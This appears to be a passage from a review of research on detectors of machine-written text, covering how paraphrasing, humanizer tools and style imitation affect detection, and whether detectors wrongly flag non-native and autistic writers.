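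When DIPPER reworded the texts in a test by McGovern and colleagues, the frequency classifier's F1 fell from 0.992 to 0.761, so rewording weakened the original fingerprint but didn't remove it. GPTZero's F1 rose from 0.407 to 0.637. McGovern and colleagues don't explain the rise, but GPTZero may have been better at recognising DIPPER's style than that of the original texts. Krishna and colleagues found a similar case in 2023. Other detectors flagged fewer texts after paraphrasing, but one called RankGen flagged 13.5% of GPT-2 XL's texts before it and 28.5% after the heaviest rewording.

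Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2025), in *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints*, compared several rewriters on machine-written Reddit comments, using the detectors Fast-DetectGPT, Binoculars and their own StyleDetect. StyleDetect converts a comment into a list of numbers that is similar for texts by the same author, whatever the topic, and checks how close the comment is to 100 known samples from the suspected model. The figures are AUROCs.

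| Rewriting | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars | StyleDetect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| Paraphrase by GPT-4o-mini | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.99 |
| Paraphrase by DIPPER | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Style transfer by TinyStyler | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.87 |

TinyStyler rewrites a text to match a sample of someone's writing. Judging by StyleDetect, it changed the style more than the other two methods did. It also made the comments much easier for Binoculars to recognise as machine-written. Paraphrasing with GPT-4o-mini made them harder for Binoculars to recognise and barely affected StyleDetect's results.

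StyleDetect had 100 samples of the suspected model's writing, a large advantage over a teacher or editor, who rarely knows which model to suspect. To test how much the samples alone helped, Rivera Soto and colleagues gave them to a detector that compares meaning instead of style. Its AUROC was 0.73 on the original comments, so the samples alone don't account for StyleDetect's 0.98. The gains for Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT also call for some caution, because Shill and Nandi found that paraphrasing can raise a detector's AUROC while the detector catches fewer texts at a 1% false positive rate.

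Whether rewording raises or lowers the score probably depends on how predictable the rewriter's wording is compared with the original's. In the test by Sadasivan and colleagues, the original passages had very low perplexity, so DIPPER's version was bound to look more human. The Reddit comments were already harder to tell from human writing (AUROC 0.79), so a rewriter could make them more predictable. The American essays that ChatGPT simplified for Liang and colleagues also fit this pattern.

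If this is right, the rewriter's style matters more than the amount of change. Shill and Nandi report a somewhat similar result. After they paraphrased both human and machine texts, the gap between the two groups' average Fast-DetectGPT scores shrank to a quarter of its former size. However, Zha, Min and Sushmita (2025), in *PADBen*, paraphrased texts repeatedly and found that although the meaning drifted, the texts kept the human-like or machine-like patterns of their originals.

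Creanga and Dinu argue that asking a model to sound human makes its text easier to detect. They had the open model Mistral-7B rewrite machine texts three times with that instruction. The share of distinct verbs among all the verbs in a text rose from 0.77 to 0.92, further from the human average of 0.57. Their classifier still flagged 95% of the rewritten texts.

The experiment shows that a request for human-sounding prose didn't get most texts past this classifier, but not that the request made detection easier. The rewritten texts had only 18 verbs on average, against 50 in the machine texts in the same comparison, and a shorter text has fewer chances to repeat a verb. The classifier's average score fell from 0.9999 to 0.9491. At the same threshold, it also flagged 76.3% of human texts, so a flag was weak evidence that a machine wrote the text.

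Rivera Soto and colleagues found that a rewriter trained to imitate particular human authors could prevent detectors, including StyleDetect, from recognizing a single document as machine-written. Machine and human writing became distinguishable again when the detector had several documents from the same source. As with a watermark, a faint but consistent bias can be measured once there is enough text.

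Detectors seem to respond partly to the effects of the training that turns a base model, which only continues text, into a chatbot that follows instructions. McGovern and colleagues found chatbots easier to detect than base models, even though the chatbots used parts of speech in slightly more human proportions. In *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found that GPTZero and Pangram gave text from the base version of Llama-3-8B probabilities of 96.7% and 98.8% of being human, against 30.3% and 17.1% for the instruction-tuned version. This suggests that these detectors track traces of instruction tuning. The reason may be the choice of training data, since a classifier trained only on chatbot text has no examples of other machine text. Masrour and colleagues, for example, left base models out of their detector's training set because such models write worse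 and few people use them.

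## Does rewording still defeat the detectors of 2026?

Whether rewording defeats detectors depends on who wrote the original text and why it was reworded. The better detectors often catch machine text almost as well after one pass through an ordinary paraphraser, but most commercial tools built to evade detectors still work. When a model rewrites a person's text, some detectors flag an eighth of the results and others flag four-fifths, and it isn't obvious that they should flag any. Studies often call all three kinds of rewriting "paraphrasing" or "humanizing", which makes their findings look more contradictory than they are.

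### One plain paraphrase

Shill and Nandi scored 720 machine-written texts from RAID, a public test collection, before and after one pass through the paraphraser DIPPER. They set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of unaltered human texts. The table omits three of their nine detectors: log-rank, which behaved much like log-likelihood, and two versions of Fast-DetectGPT with smaller scoring models. Lastde is a zero-shot detector that treats a text's word probabilities as a series over time.

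| Detector | AUROC, original | AUROC, paraphrased | Detected, original | Detected, paraphrased | Detected, synonyms swapped in | Paraphrased human texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.854 | 0.935 | 74% | 68% | 30% | 14% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.828 | 0.913 | 69% | 59% | 22% | 20% |
| Lastde | 0.840 | 0.814 | 41% | 18% | 9% | 1% |
| Log-likelihood | 0.752 | 0.693 | 21% | 6% | 9% | 0% |
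| RADAR | 0.874 | 0.857 | 24% | 21% | 16% | 3% |
| RoBERTa classifier | 0.724 | 0.814 | 23% | 19% | 17% | 7% |

All nine detectors caught fewer texts after the paraphrase, but the strongest ones lost little. The drop for Binoculars is only just distinguishable from chance (95% interval 1 to 13 percentage points). Lastde and log-likelihood lost more than half their detections.

AUROC nevertheless rose for five of the nine. It can rise while the detection rate falls because DIPPER makes the scores of machine texts more uniform. RAID includes output from older base models, some of which Binoculars can't distinguish from human writing, and a rewrite in DIPPER's style probably makes that output easier to detect, which raises AUROC. But some texts that had scored above the strict threshold now fall below it, which lowers the detection rate.

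On DetectRL, a second collection, DIPPER raised the detection rate for five detectors, lowered it for three and left one unchanged. Shill and Nandi's statement in their summary that all nine caught less is therefore true only of RAID. They also conclude that "incidental" paraphrasing, done without a detector in mind, has stopped working, but their own figures don't support this as a general rule. DetectRL also contains machine texts that a program translated into another language and back. Translation software isn't built to evade detectors, so this paraphrasing is incidental too, yet Binoculars caught 9% of those texts, against 73% of the originals. The safer conclusion is that DIPPER in particular has little effect on the better detectors.

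Baidya and colleagues also saw AUROC rise after light rewriting. They had a small open model rewrite 200 machine-written answers from each of two collections, with instructions to sound less formulaic, and ran five classifiers trained on ChatGPT's answers. AUROC rose in nine of the ten combinations of classifier and collection. In the tenth, their table shows it falling from 0.990 to 0.951, although their text says it never fell. A second, heavier rewrite lowered AUROC below its starting value in eight of the ten combinations. AUROC still stayed above 0.85 except for one classifier on one collection, where it had been close to chance before any rewriting.

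These gains may not mean that the classifiers caught more texts at a strict threshold, because Baidya and colleagues give no detection rate at 1% false positives. Their rewriter was also weak, with 1.5 billion parameters, and a current model might leave fewer traces of its own.

### Altering the human texts too

Most robustness tests alter the machine texts and leave the human texts alone. Shill and Nandi object that people also have their writing corrected, reformatted and paraphrased. Their two-sided test alters both groups in the same way. If S is the detector's score, H and M are the human and machine texts, and Hₐ and Mₐ are the altered versions, the usual one-sided test computes

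AUROC₁ = AUROC( S(H), S(Mₐ) )

and the two-sided test computes

AUROC₂ = AUROC( S(Hₐ), S(Mₐ) )

For DIPPER on RAID, this lowers the AUROC of Binoculars from 0.93 to 0.81, below the 0.85 it had on unaltered texts. Paraphrasing moves human texts toward the machine end of the scale too. At a threshold meant to flag 1% of human texts, Binoculars flagged 14% of paraphrased human texts and Fast-DetectGPT 20%.

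Across both collections, Shill and Nandi tried 162 combinations of detector and alteration. The one-sided test showed a significant rise in AUROC in 31. The two-sided test showed no significant rises and 93 significant falls.

If software adds extra spaces to a person's text, that person is still the author, and a flag on the text is wrong. DIPPER is a language model that replaces much of the wording, so a flag on its output is partly right even when a person wrote the original. The two-sided test counts both flags as errors, so its results are most convincing for changes that leave the person's words alone or that another person made, such as professional editing. *Style as a Confound* shows that such editing raised the scores of some detectors and lowered those of others across 135,389 documents.

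The clearest false positives come from changes that readers can't see. After Shill and Nandi inserted invisible characters into human texts, the log-likelihood detector flagged 98% of those from RAID and all 1,440 from DetectRL. Testing the change on machine texts alone would have been misleading, because AUROC on RAID rose from 0.75 to almost 1.00 when only those were altered but was 0.58 when both groups were. Fast-DetectGPT flagged 2% of the altered human texts when it used GPT-Neo for scoring, but 99.9% when it used a pair of Falcon models, which are more accurate on clean text.

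These tricks are easy to undo. Shill and Nandi wrote a cleaning step that deletes invisible characters, replaces look-alike letters from other alphabets and collapses repeated spaces. It cut log-likelihood's false positive rate on the altered RAID texts from 98.5% back to 1.0%. For texts with look-alike letters, detection returned to between 86% and 104% of its original level, depending on the detector. However, cleaning with a much longer list of look-alike characters changed 15% of the untouched RAID documents and led four of the nine detectors to flag more human texts.

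No cleaning step can reverse a synonym swap, because the new word is made of ordinary characters, just like the old one. Replacing about a fifth of the words in each RAID text cut Binoculars' score from 74% to 30%, a much bigger drop than DIPPER caused, even though DIPPER rewrote far more. Shill and Nandi say that the swaps preserve meaning, since the new texts had an average similarity of 0.92 to the originals, compared with 0.87 for DIPPER. But this measure compares numerical summaries of whole texts, so it may stay high even when one wrong synonym makes a sentence false.

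Shill and Nandi also tried paraphrasing as a defence, reasoning that someone who tunes a disguised text to a detector can't control how another paraphraser will change it afterwards. They made five paraphrases of each of 100 human and 100 machine texts and ran Fast-DetectGPT on those instead of the texts themselves. The extra rewriting removed more evidence of origin than it recovered. AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.81, and from 0.96 to 0.77 when the machine texts had already been paraphrased.

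The length of a text can matter as much as rewording. Fast-DetectGPT caught 72% of machine texts at full length but only 32% when the same texts were cut to 50 words. RADAR's detection rate rose from 24% to 74% on the shortened texts, but it also flagged 61% of 50-word human texts. Binoculars was stable at every length.

Detection also depends on the model that wrote the text. Binoculars separated ChatGPT's texts from human ones perfectly (AUROC 1.000) but did worse than guessing (0.430) on randomly sampled text from MPT, an older open model. That gap is three times the largest drop that any alteration caused in Binoculars' score. For eight of the nine detectors, the choice of model made more difference than the worst alteration. A reported detection rate therefore depends heavily on which models the testers included. Both of these collections date from 2024.

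### Rewriting built to evade

Shill and Nandi limit their conclusion to plain paraphrasing and acknowledge that paraphrasers built for evasion still defeat detectors. In *Humanized but Still True?*, Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026) audited 11 humanizers, the commercial tools for evading detection. They used a public benchmark that runs the tools every month on the same machine-written sources. In the October round, the tools rewrote 33 sources, including essays, blog posts, business emails and news articles, which produced 363 texts.

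Seven commercial detectors had scored every rewrite. The average probability they gave that a tool's output was human-written ranged from 0.13 to 0.96. Two tools averaged below 0.2, so the detectors still recognised most of their output, and the other nine averaged 0.60 or higher. Buying a humanizer therefore doesn't guarantee getting past a detector, but most of these tools did so more often than not. These figures are average scores, not shares of texts that passed, and the benchmark doesn't measure false positives because it has no human texts of the same kinds.

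Results for a single tool can also vary widely. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) put machine-rewritten abstracts of academic papers through one humanizer, and Pangram and GPTZero then flagged fewer than 4% of them. The same company's tool was among the 11 in the audit, where the detectors recognised most of its output. The two studies used different texts and sets of detectors, and perhaps different versions and settings of the tool, so it's hard to say which difference mattered. Measurements of how well a humanizer evades detectors, or how well a detector resists humanizers, probably go out of date quickly.

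Liang and colleagues left open in 2023 how rewording affects a text's content. Wang and colleagues wrote a program that lists the numbers, dates, names and quoted phrases in a source and checks whether each one appears in the rewrite. Of the 33 sources, 20 contained at least one such item. Each tool changed or dropped at least one item in 35% to 65% of those 20 documents.

That range overstates how often the rewrites became false. Most of the changes were to phrases in quotation marks, and nine of the 15 phrases were not reported speech but text such as sample lines for asking a manager for a promotion. The tools altered numbers or names in between 11% and 58% of the documents. A second checker also rejected about one in six of the program's findings, treating a change from "two decades" to "twenty years", for example, as harmless.

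However, the program misses errors that leave the numbers in place. One source advised resting two to three days before an event, and the rewrite said to take it easy the day before. The program counted this as correct because the number 2 appeared elsewhere in the text. With 20 documents per tool, these percentages are rough, but many humanized texts clearly contain factual changes that their users may not notice.

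Wang and colleagues found only a weak tendency for tools that evade detectors better to damage the content more (rank correlation −0.46, 95% interval −0.65 to 0.08). The two tools least successful at evading detectors gained little from rewording, yet they changed facts in about half of the eligible documents.

Wang and colleagues also looked for a detector that could recognise humanized text. They took 92 prose passages from US federal agencies, had chatbots rewrite them in a stereotypically machine-like style, and ran the results through an open humanizer. They then asked a decision model, a general-purpose model that returns a probability for each possible answer to a question, who had produced each passage. Its AUROC for separating the human originals from the humanized versions was 0.864, compared with between 0.65 and 0.69 for Binoculars, Fast-DetectGPT, RADAR and OpenAI's old GPT-2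 classifier.

The decision model is promising but far from a solution. At 5% false positives, it caught 57% of the humanized passages, compared with 5% to 20% for the other four detectors. But at a probability cutoff of 0.5, it labelled 24% of the human originals as machine text. In a small pilot on texts from the commercial humanizers, it had no advantage over Binoculars or Fast-DetectGPT. On the federal passages, Wang and colleagues compared it only with open detectors, most of them several years old, and tested no commercial ones.

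For the 38 passages that chatbots of 2026 had rewritten, Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT tended to rate the chatbots' versions as more human than the originals, even before any humanizing. Their AUROCs were 0.37 and 0.39. Over all 92 passages, the humanizer made the machine versions easier for both detectors to recognise. Wang and colleagues ruled out differences in line breaks but don't know why the AUROCs for the chatbot versions were so low. It may matter that the chatbots were rewriting human text rather than composing their own.

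### When a model rewrites human text

Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, compared this case directly with ordinary machine writing. They started from 1,800 human-written news articles, stories and web pages. For each one, four open models each wrote a new text on the same topic, rewrote their own text, and rewrote the human text. For both rewrites, the researchers told the models to keep the meaning and change the wording and sentence structure where possible. The table gives detection rates at a 1% false positive rate.

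| Detector | Fresh machine text | Machine text, rewritten by the same model | Human text, rewritten by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 91.2% | 78.3% | 30.8% |
| Binoculars | 93.5% | 83.0% | 15.1% |
| RADAR | 66.8% | 64.6% | 12.2% |

Two older trained classifiers caught less than 3% in every column. The middle column fits the other evidence on plain paraphrasing, since a second pass by the same model lowered the detectors' results by at most 13 points.

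The texts in the last column began as human writing. Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars flagged 1% of them before a model rewrote them and between 12% and 31% afterwards, so a model's rewriting appears to push human text toward the machine end of the scale but usually not past the threshold. Perrone and Romano describe this result as a drop of 60 to 78 points, which is slightly odd because these texts never had a detection rate of 91% to fall from.

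The models changed the human texts more than their own, by an average of 0.60 versus 0.35 on a scale from 0 (no edits) to 1 (complete replacement). Perrone and Romano acknowledge that they therefore can't separate the effect of a text's origin from that of how much the model changed it. But the imbalance seems more likely to have narrowed the gap than to have caused it. If more rewriting makes a human text look more machine-like, lighter rewriting would have left even fewer human texts above the threshold.

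*Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (2026) supports that assumption. It introduces a zero-shot detector and tests it on 936 human drafts that models had edited to different degrees and 936 wholly machine-written texts. The test counts the edited drafts as human. The detector's AUROC was 0.935 for untouched drafts, 0.881 when models had changed 20% to 40% of the text, 0.823 for 40% to 60% and 0.777 for 60% to 80%. More editing made the drafts harder to tell from machine text, but most of the separation remained.

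A likely reason is that a model that has to keep someone's facts, names and order of points can't replace them with more predictable ones. Editing also seems to leave different traces from machine writing. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, measured 14 features of style in about 45,000 human and machine texts and 273,420 human texts that models had edited. Machine-written texts had a more varied vocabulary than human ones and spread their word use more evenly. Edited texts had only a slightly more varied vocabulary than their originals, and their word use was less even. The main sign of editing was a change in the proportion of content words, which helped little in recognising fully machine-written text. A detector trained to recognise machine writing may therefore rely on the wrong features when it is used on edited text.

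Whether a detection rate of 15% to 31% is a failure depends on the rule being enforced. For a publisher that bans all machine wording, it is a failure because at least two-thirds of the offending texts get through. For a school that lets students use a chatbot to improve their English, the same figure is a false positive rate, 15 to 31 times the 1% that the threshold was supposed to guarantee. No detector can satisfy both, because the same texts break the publisher's rule but are allowed by the school's.

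*'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues, 2026) separates a text's history, meaning which words came from the person, the model or both, from the rule that turns this history into a verdict. One possible rule flags a document once the share of machine words reaches some limit. Another flags only sentences that came from a forbidden request, so it might allow a request for a grammar check but not one for an argument. Dycke and colleagues collected more than 350 texts, recording every edit and request, and found that detectors often did well under one definition and poorly under another. The finished text doesn't show what the writer asked for, so a detector that has only that text can apply a rule about requests only by guessing.

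Commercial detectors can be much more sensitive to a model's editing than the open ones in *ARB*. Karr and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash improve the prose of published abstracts. Among abstracts from 2013 to 2015, Pangram flagged 64% of the edited versions and GPTZero 38%. Neither flagged any of the originals, so a loose threshold can't explain the difference from *ARB*. For abstracts from 2023 to 2025, they flagged 80% and 49% of the edited versions, although a chatbot may have helped write some of those originals. When Gemini wrote a new abstract from the article itself, Pangram flagged about 97% and GPTZero about 85%.

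Karr and colleagues use the improved abstracts to represent editing that university guidelines allow, and conclude that honest users of AI face more risk than those who use a humanizer. The comparison is a reasonable warning, but the editing was fairly heavy. The instructions were to improve the prose and make it sound more human, not just to correct grammar or spelling, and some universities would not allow that. The study doesn't show how often these detectors flag a text after a simple grammar check.

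A detector could also report editing as a separate result. *MixDetect* (2026) describes a program that estimates, word by word, how much a model has edited a text. It sorts texts into human-written, machine-edited and machine-written with a macro-F1 of 0.916. Its estimate of machine editing hardly changes when one person edits another's writing, and it falls when a person edits machine-written text. A school would still have to decide what to allow, but its rules could refer to this result.

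### Imitating an author

Most of the open detectors in these studies are older than the models people now use. The research organisation Epoch AI tested the versions of Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai that were current in June 2026. The machine-written texts came from three leading models of the time, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The human texts were 495 passages of about 500 words by 99 bloggers, fiction writers and scientists, all written before ChatGPT's release.

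No detector missed more than two of the 297 passages (0.7%) generated from a short, plain prompt. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the human passages. Originality.ai flagged 19 (3.8%), 16 of which were fiction. These results are much better than any in the RAID tests and suggest that a good commercial detector can easily recognise plain output from a current chatbot.

Epoch AI then showed the models samples of an author's work and asked for a new piece in the same style. The detectors missed between 10% and 18% of these imitations. The models wrote each piece from scratch, so this tested imitation rather than paraphrasing. Epoch AI didn't test paraphrasers, humanizers or editing by hand. But the result fits the earlier finding by Rivera Soto and colleagues that a rewriter trained to imitate particular people could hide single documents from detectors.

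The detectors missed between 1% and 5% of the imitations of fiction, and between 24% and 29% of those of scientific writing. Scientific prose follows strict conventions, so a scientist's style may differ less from a model's to begin with. Some of the misses were verdicts of "Mixed", which Pangram and GPTZero can return for a text that is partly human and partly machine-written. Epoch AI counted these as failures because the imitations were entirely machine-written. Counting them as detections would lower Pangram's misses from 10% to 6% and GPTZero's from 11% to 9%.

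## Are detectors still biased against non-native writers?

Liang and colleagues measured an average false positive rate of 61% on TOEFL essays, but that figure no longer applies to the best-known commercial detectors. On learners' essays of at least 300 words, three vendors report rates between 0% and 1.4%, about the same as for native speakers. Independent evidence is scarcer and less reassuring. A fourth commercial detector recently flagged 23% of the same TOEFL essays, and many free detectors still flag learners more often than native speakers, though usually by a small margin. Short texts are more likely to be wrongly flagged. The language matters too, since a study of learners of Czech found no consistent bias against them.

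### Detectors trained on learners' essays

The best evidence that the bias is avoidable comes from ETS, which runs the GRE, an exam for admission to graduate school. In *Detecting ChatGPT-generated essays in a large-scale writing assessment* (2024), Yang Jiang and three colleagues trained detectors on GRE essays. The detectors identified machine-written essays with close to 100% accuracy, and the team found no bias against non-native speakers. According to Emi's *How accurate is Pangram AI Detection on ESL?* (2025), the study covered around 2,000 essays by non-native speakers and used simple classifiers with hand-built features.

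One of those features was perplexity, which Liang and colleagues had blamed for the bias. But a trained classifier can weigh perplexity against other evidence. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Essays with GRE Analytical Writing Assessment*, Zhong, Hao and colleagues (2024) trained similar detectors on perplexity and measures from e-rater, the program that helps score the GRE. E-rater counts mistakes in grammar, punctuation, word use and style. Learners make many more of these mistakes than chatbots, which make almost none, so the mistakes are evidence that a person wrote the essay.

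An invented classifier shows how this could remove the bias. Suppose training on learners' essays leads to the rule

score = 6 − 0.2 × perplexity − errors per 100 words

and the detector flags any essay with a score above zero. The last column shows a cruder detector that flags every essay with a perplexity below 15.

| Essay | Perplexity | Errors per 100 words | Score | Flagged by the rule | Flagged on perplexity alone |
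|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot's | 10 | 0 | 4.0 | yes | yes |
| Native speaker's | 30 | 1 | −1.0 | no | no |
| Learner's | 12 | 5 | −1.4 | no | yes |
| Learner's, after correction | 11 | 0 | 3.8 | yes | yes |

The classifier can learn to give errors this much weight only if its training data include learners' essays labeled "human". If the data include only native speakers' essays, they might contain no human text with low perplexity. However, as the last row shows, a learner who has someone correct the essay loses the protection that the mistakes gave.

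Machine text is also unusually easy to detect in exams. Hao (2026) explains in *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* that the questions are fixed, candidates write under supervision and a time limit, and the testing company has plenty of genuine answers to train a detector on. Hao, who works at ETS, considers accurate detection in open settings an unsolved problem. Emi, who works at Pangram, calls the GRE experiment simplified and contrived but accepts that enough non-native writing in the training data reduces the bias. A university that buys a detector usually can't check whether the training data included writing by students like its own.

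### Vocabulary and mistakes

Learners' mistakes also affect detectors that don't count mistakes, because they raise perplexity, while a small vocabulary lowers it. *Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) compared the two effects in Czech and English by scoring essays with a small Llama model.

The 450 essays by learners of Czech had a typical perplexity of about 32, against 24 for 450 essays by Czech schoolchildren. The order was reversed in the essays from the 2023 study, at about 12 for the TOEFL essays and 20 for the American ones. These figures are exponentials of the average log-perplexities in the paper, and only comparisons within a language mean much because the model handles the two languages differently. With roughly 90 essays in each group, the English difference is far too large to be chance, which is evidence the original paper lacked. Al Ali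 and colleagues suggest that in Czech, learners' mistakes raise perplexity more than their small vocabulary lowers it, because the language's complicated word endings give them more to get wrong.

Perplexity also fell as learners improved. The 29 essays by advanced learners of Czech had a typical perplexity of about 19, close to the 17 for essays by native speakers aged 16 to 18. If the same is true in English, a learner who writes plainly and correctly may be at greater risk of being wrongly flagged than a beginner.

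Al Ali and colleagues then ran Plagramme, a commercial detector that had done well on their Czech texts, on the original English essays. It flagged 21 of the 91 TOEFL essays (23.1%) and none of the American ones. They call this notable progress, since the best detector of 2023 flagged 48%. The gap between the two groups is still serious, though with so few essays the true rate for TOEFL essays could be anywhere from about 16% to 33%. The researchers reached these verdicts by averaging Plagramme's scores for single sentences, so the product itself might present the essays differently.

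Plagramme's scores had almost no correlation with perplexity on these essays, so predictability doesn't seem to be why it flagged the learners. A company could therefore stop using perplexity and still have a biased detector.

A gap between groups can also come from how the text is formatted. One of Al Ali and colleagues' own classifiers flagged 47.6% of essays by learners of Czech but only 28.4% of those by native children. The children's files contained non-breaking spaces, an invisible formatting character that the classifier associated with human writing. With ordinary spaces instead, it flagged 57.6% of the children's essays, more than the learners'. Across the study's detectors, neither native nor non-native writers of Czech were consistently flagged more often.

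### Commercial detectors and essay length

In 2023, Turnitin's product chief told The Markup that the company's detector shouldn't be biased against non-native writers. Turnitin later tested it on public collections of essays. For documents of at least 300 words, its minimum for a verdict, Turnitin reported that the detector wrongly flagged learners and native speakers at slightly different rates, but the difference was not statistically significant. Both rates were slightly above its 1% target. Pangram has since published results on the same collections, and GPTZero on a newer release of one of them. The first three rows below are vendors' figures.

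| Detector | Who tested it | Texts | Learners flagged | Native speakers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turnitin, 2023 | its maker | three collections, 300+ words | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Pangram, 2025 | its maker | same collections, 300+ words | 0.02% | 0.00% |
| GPTZero 5.0, 2026 | its maker | nearly the same, 300+ words | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Plagramme | Al Ali and colleagues | the essays from 2023 | 23.1% | 0.0% |

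The vendors' samples are much larger than the original study's. Emi reports eight false positives in 25,021 learners' texts, and GPTZero reports none in 13,461 texts of 300 words or more by non-native writers. If those texts were a fair sample, GPTZero's actual false positive rate is probably below 0.03%. GPTZero also reports no false positives on the 91 TOEFL essays, but this is much weaker evidence, because a detector with a 4% false positive rate could flag none of them by chance.

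It is harder to tell whether the samples are fair, because the collections are public and a vendor can train on them or choose a model version that does well on them. Emi states that Pangram keeps the four collections in its test out of training. GPTZero kept part of PERSUADE, a collection of American school essays, out of training, which implies that it trained on the rest. Two of the other collections it tested, ASAP 2.0 and ELLIPSE, are extensions of PERSUADE, so some of their essays may also have been in its training data.

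Independent checks support the low overall rates. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero rarely labeled admission essays from before ChatGPT's release as "AI". They made more mistakes when the researchers also counted the label "mixed", which a suspicious reader might well treat as an accusation. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports that a newer version, Pangram 4, flagged two of 20,100 web pages from before the spread of chatbots. Neither result is broken down by the writer's first language, so they don't show whether the detectors wrongly flag learners more often.

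The 300-word minimum matters because Turnitin did find a gap below it. *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026) describes that gap as significant only for the shorter texts. Turnitin also acknowledges a higher false positive rate on short submissions in general.

Simple statistics can explain why a bias would appear mainly in short texts. Suppose a detector flags scores above 1, and human texts by native speakers average 0 while those by learners average 0.3. If the scores in each group have a standard deviation of 0.3 at 600 words, the detector flags 0.04% of the native speakers' texts and 1% of the learners'. At 150 words, a quarter of the length, the standard deviation roughly doubles to 0.6, and the rates become 5% and 12%. The difference in average scores is 0.3 at both lengths, but the gap in flags grows from one percentage point to seven.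 A modest study would easily miss the gap in the longer texts, so a result that isn't statistically significant doesn't mean that the bias has gone.

*How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) recommends against basing a decision about an individual on a short-text detector alone. It also proposes withholding a verdict when the evidence is weak.

### Free detectors on school essays

The largest independent test on learners' essays covers only free detectors. In *Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection*, Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues (2025) ran 16 of them on 41,743 persuasive essays by students in grades 6 to 12 at American schools. The schools had classed the writers of 10,664 of these essays as English learners. The learners and the other students are therefore more comparable than Chinese exam candidates and American eighth-graders.

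Twelve of the 16 detectors gave learners' essays a higher average machine score than other essays, and four gave them a lower one. Most of the differences were small. For four detectors, being a learner was a statistically significant predictor of errors and accounted for more than 5% of what the statistical model could explain. Three of those four were poor detectors, and two of them did worse than guessing at telling machine essays from human ones. The most accurate detector, Desklib, had an AUROC of 0.994 and showed almost no difference between the groups. Better detectors generally showed less bias, although the correlation was moderate.

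The statistical model may understate the bias. It held perplexity and essay length constant, so it compared learners with other writers whose essays were equally predictable. If learners get flagged because their wording is predictable, this removes much of the effect. The average scores don't have this flaw, but they are of little use for judging the few essays that a strict threshold would flag. Stowe and colleagues set thresholds that made false positives and false negatives about equal, which is much looser than limiting false positives to 1%.

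Seven detectors flagged non-White learners significantly more often than the rest of the students, and only one did so for White learners. Sample size may explain part of that contrast, since a real difference is harder to establish in a small group, and there were 1,221 essays by White learners compared with 9,443 by non-White learners. Most detectors were also more likely to flag essays by Asian and Pacific Islander students, which is relevant because the TOEFL essays came from a Chinese website.

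### The same manuscript before and after editing

Park and colleagues scored each non-native author's manuscript before and after professional editing, so they did not have to compare groups. The editors were native speakers working for Wordvice, an editing company. The table gives false positive rates for some of the 13 detectors on texts from 2018 to 2022. LastDE+ is a variant of the zero-shot detector Lastde.

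| Detector | Before editing | After editing |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| LastDE+ | 19.9% | 27.3% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| RADAR | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Log-rank | 100.0% | 100.0% |

If non-native English triggered the flags, editing it to read more like native English should reduce them. MAGE's false positive rate did fall, by more than half, and heavier editing lowered its scores further. But the rates rose with Fast-DetectGPT and LastDE+, so the writers' uncorrected English had made these detectors less likely to flag them.

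This seems to contradict the 2023 experiment, in which the flags largely disappeared after ChatGPT made TOEFL essays sound more native, but the two kinds of editing were different. ChatGPT was told to enrich the vocabulary, which makes a text less predictable. Professional editors mainly correct mistakes and smooth phrasing, which probably makes it more predictable, and they barely changed the ratio of distinct words to all words (from 0.407 to 0.412). Both results fit Al Ali and colleagues' account, in which vocabulary and mistakes push the score in opposite directions.

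The false positive rates themselves are much less reliable than the changes. Park and colleagues used unmodified detectors, but converted each score to a scale from 0 to 1 and flagged everything above 0.5. After this conversion, a text passes the plain log-likelihood detector as human only if its perplexity is above about 148. The human answers that Baidya and colleagues scored had a median perplexity of 26. A text passes the log-rank detector only if its average log-rank is above 5.5, which means the model ranks a typical word about 245th among its predictions. Nearly all human writing would fail these tests, so the rates near 100% are not evidence of anything particular to non-native authors.

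The 0.0% for Binoculars is also doubtful because the paper's printed formula gives a higher machine score to a higher Binoculars ratio, whereas Hans and colleagues treat a low ratio as the sign of machine text. If the formula is correct and the ratio is the usual one, the average manuscript had a ratio of about 0.905, just above the usual threshold of 0.901, and Binoculars would normally flag a large share of the manuscripts. If Park and colleagues inverted the ratio or misprinted the formula, the low rate may be genuine.

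Park and colleagues write that the changes in false positive rates don't depend on the threshold, but this isn't quite right, since log-rank already flagged every manuscript and its rate couldn't rise. A second table for the same years gives somewhat different rates, such as a fall from 21.9% to 8.9% for MAGE, but both tables show the same direction of change for MAGE and for Fast-DetectGPT.

The study has no manuscripts by native speakers, so it can't measure a gap between native and non-native writers. It also has no machine-written texts and no commercial detectors. One of the three authors works for Wordvice, which supplied the data, although the results are poor publicity for the company because several detectors rated the manuscripts as more likely to be machine-written after editing.

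### Other groups of writers

Autistic writers have also reported false accusations, and Chambers and Kelley tested whether a detector treats their writing differently. They collected about 60,000 Reddit posts, one per user, from 13 forums for autistic people and 12 general forums with similar personal stories. OpenAI's old GPT-2 classifier flagged 1.9% of the posts from the autism forums and 1.5% of the others. The general posts were longer, so the researchers repeated the test on posts cut to 300 words. The classifier then flagged 1.7% of the autism forum posts and 1.2% of the others.

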